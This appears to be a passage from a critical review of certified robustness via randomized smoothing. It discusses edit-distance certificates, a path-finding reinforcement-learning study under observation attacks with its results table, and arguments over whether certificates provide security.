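Random deletion can also protect against inserted words. Suppose the program deletes each token independently with probability 0.9. If an attacker inserts a word, 90% of the copies lose it and look like copies of the original. One insertion therefore changes a vote share by at most 10 percentage points, and r insertions change it by at most 1 − 0.9^r. The same bound holds for removed and replaced words, so it applies to edit distance, the number of insertions, removals and replacements separating two texts. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, cite 2023 work by Huang and colleagues on edit-distance certificates for sequence classifiers.

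These methods count votes for a label. A language model may phrase each answer differently, so the vote has to be on some property of the answer, such as whether the model refuses a request. The certificate then covers only that property. Adding noise to embeddings during training, as *PRISM* does, provides no certificate by itself. Cullen and colleagues note that research on certificates still focuses heavily on classifiers and ℓp norms, and they warn that future AI systems may fit neither.

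### A path-finding policy

A control policy chooses an action from what it observes, so an attacker can try to change the action by altering the observation. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026) studies four simulated robots that have to reach their goals on an 8-by-8 grid without colliding. All four use the same network. Each robot sees a 5-by-5 window of cells, with three numbers per cell, and either waits or moves in one of four directions.

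Ahmed compared ordinary reinforcement learning, adversarial training, and adversarial training combined with MACER's radius term. (The printed radius term uses vote counts, which have no useful gradient, so the program presumably uses probabilities.) Two further policies were trained with the radius term afterwards, on situations that an already trained policy had encountered. The table gives success, the share of robots that reach their goals, for clean observations and for the worst of 21 kinds of disturbance. It also gives the mean certified ℓ2 radius at σ = 0.10.

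| Training | Clean success | Worst case | Mean radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.8% | 2.5% | 0.088 |
| Adversarial | 96.7% | 59.2% | 0.139 |
| Adversarial and MACER | 95.0% | 77.5% | 0.141 |
| MACER afterwards | 59.2% | 8.3% | 0.183 |
| Adversarial, then MACER afterwards | 57.5% | 0.8% | 0.207 |

The radii belong to smoothed versions of the policies, which choose actions by voting over noisy observations. Smoothing brought clean success to about 65% for every policy, a drop of some 30 percentage points for the three good ones, so Ahmed deploys the policies without it. He says that the certificate therefore does not cover the deployed policies, and he uses the radius only as an indicator of how smooth the network is. Even as an indicator it is unreliable here, because the two policies with the largest radii did worst. A large radius means that the policy's action is stable, even if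 that action is a bad one.

The certified radii are also too small for the attacks in the study. With 75 numbers per observation, an ℓ2 radius of 0.141 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of 0.016, whereas the attacks change each number by up to 0.20 or 0.30. For control, the smallest radius in an episode matters more than the mean. An attacker who cannot change any action cannot change the outcome, but guaranteeing this requires a large enough radius at every step.

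Lost information is unlikely to explain the low success of the smoothed policies. Every number in a clean observation is 0 or 1, so at σ = 0.10 rounding would restore all 75 numbers in all but about two of 100,000 noisy copies. Rounding would also undo any attack that changes each number by less than 0.5, though not disturbances that erase or flip numbers. Ahmed rules out such preprocessing from the start because the study is about training. The results are therefore evidence about how training affects a network, but they do not establish that this task requires a trade-off between success and certified stability.

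The worst-case figures also need caution. Ahmed attributes the 2.5% to a single gradient step of size 0.20, yet the same policy kept 72.5% success at that size under PGD with five restarts, which should be the stronger attack. The PGD results favour the combined training by a smaller margin, with 82.5% against 72.5% at size 0.20 and 75.8% against 42.5% at 0.30. Ahmed repeated only the final stage of the combined training with different random seeds, and did not test larger grids or teams.

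### Whether a certificate provides security

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security, mainly because a certificate gives the distance to the nearest change of label but does not show whether the current label is right. An image that an attacker has already altered can also get a certificate.

This is correct, but a certificate on a received image still provides some information about attacks. If the certified radius is 0.5, every image within that distance gets the same label, including the original if the attacker moved it by less than 0.5, so such an attack cannot have changed the label. Cullen and colleagues accept that the label stays constant when the attacker's limit is known and lies within the certified radius, so their claim that only the absence of a certificate is reliable, actionable information goes too far. A missing certificate is weak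 evidence of an attack, because smoothed classifiers also fail to certify many unaltered photographs.

Another argument is that certificates help attackers. No adversarial example can exist within the certified radius, so an attacker who knows the radius can skip all shorter perturbations and search more efficiently beyond it. But publishing the radius does not create new adversarial examples or make the guarantee false, and an attacker with a copy of the network can compute the radius anyway. Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access, which has little downside and would help when the attacker can only send queries.

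Their argument about mismatched norms is stronger. They prove that an ℓ2 certificate of radius r in d dimensions does not rule out ℓ∞ attacks larger than r/√d. Dividing by √d reduces a radius of 0.5 on ImageNet to a third of a grey level. They add that rotating or shifting an image can move it a large ℓp distance without looking suspicious to a person. A defender often cannot choose which kind of change an attacker will use.

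Cullen and colleagues also expect the word "guarantee" to make users complacent about other protections. They argue this mainly by analogy with differential privacy, where they see a risk that formal guarantees become advertising. They offer no measurements of how people who deploy classifiers interpret a certified radius. They answer the argument that any improvement helps by saying that false confidence could outweigh the benefit. That is plausible where a certificate applies to a smoothed model but the user runs the unsmoothed one, though it would take studies of actual deployments to show whether users make this mistake.
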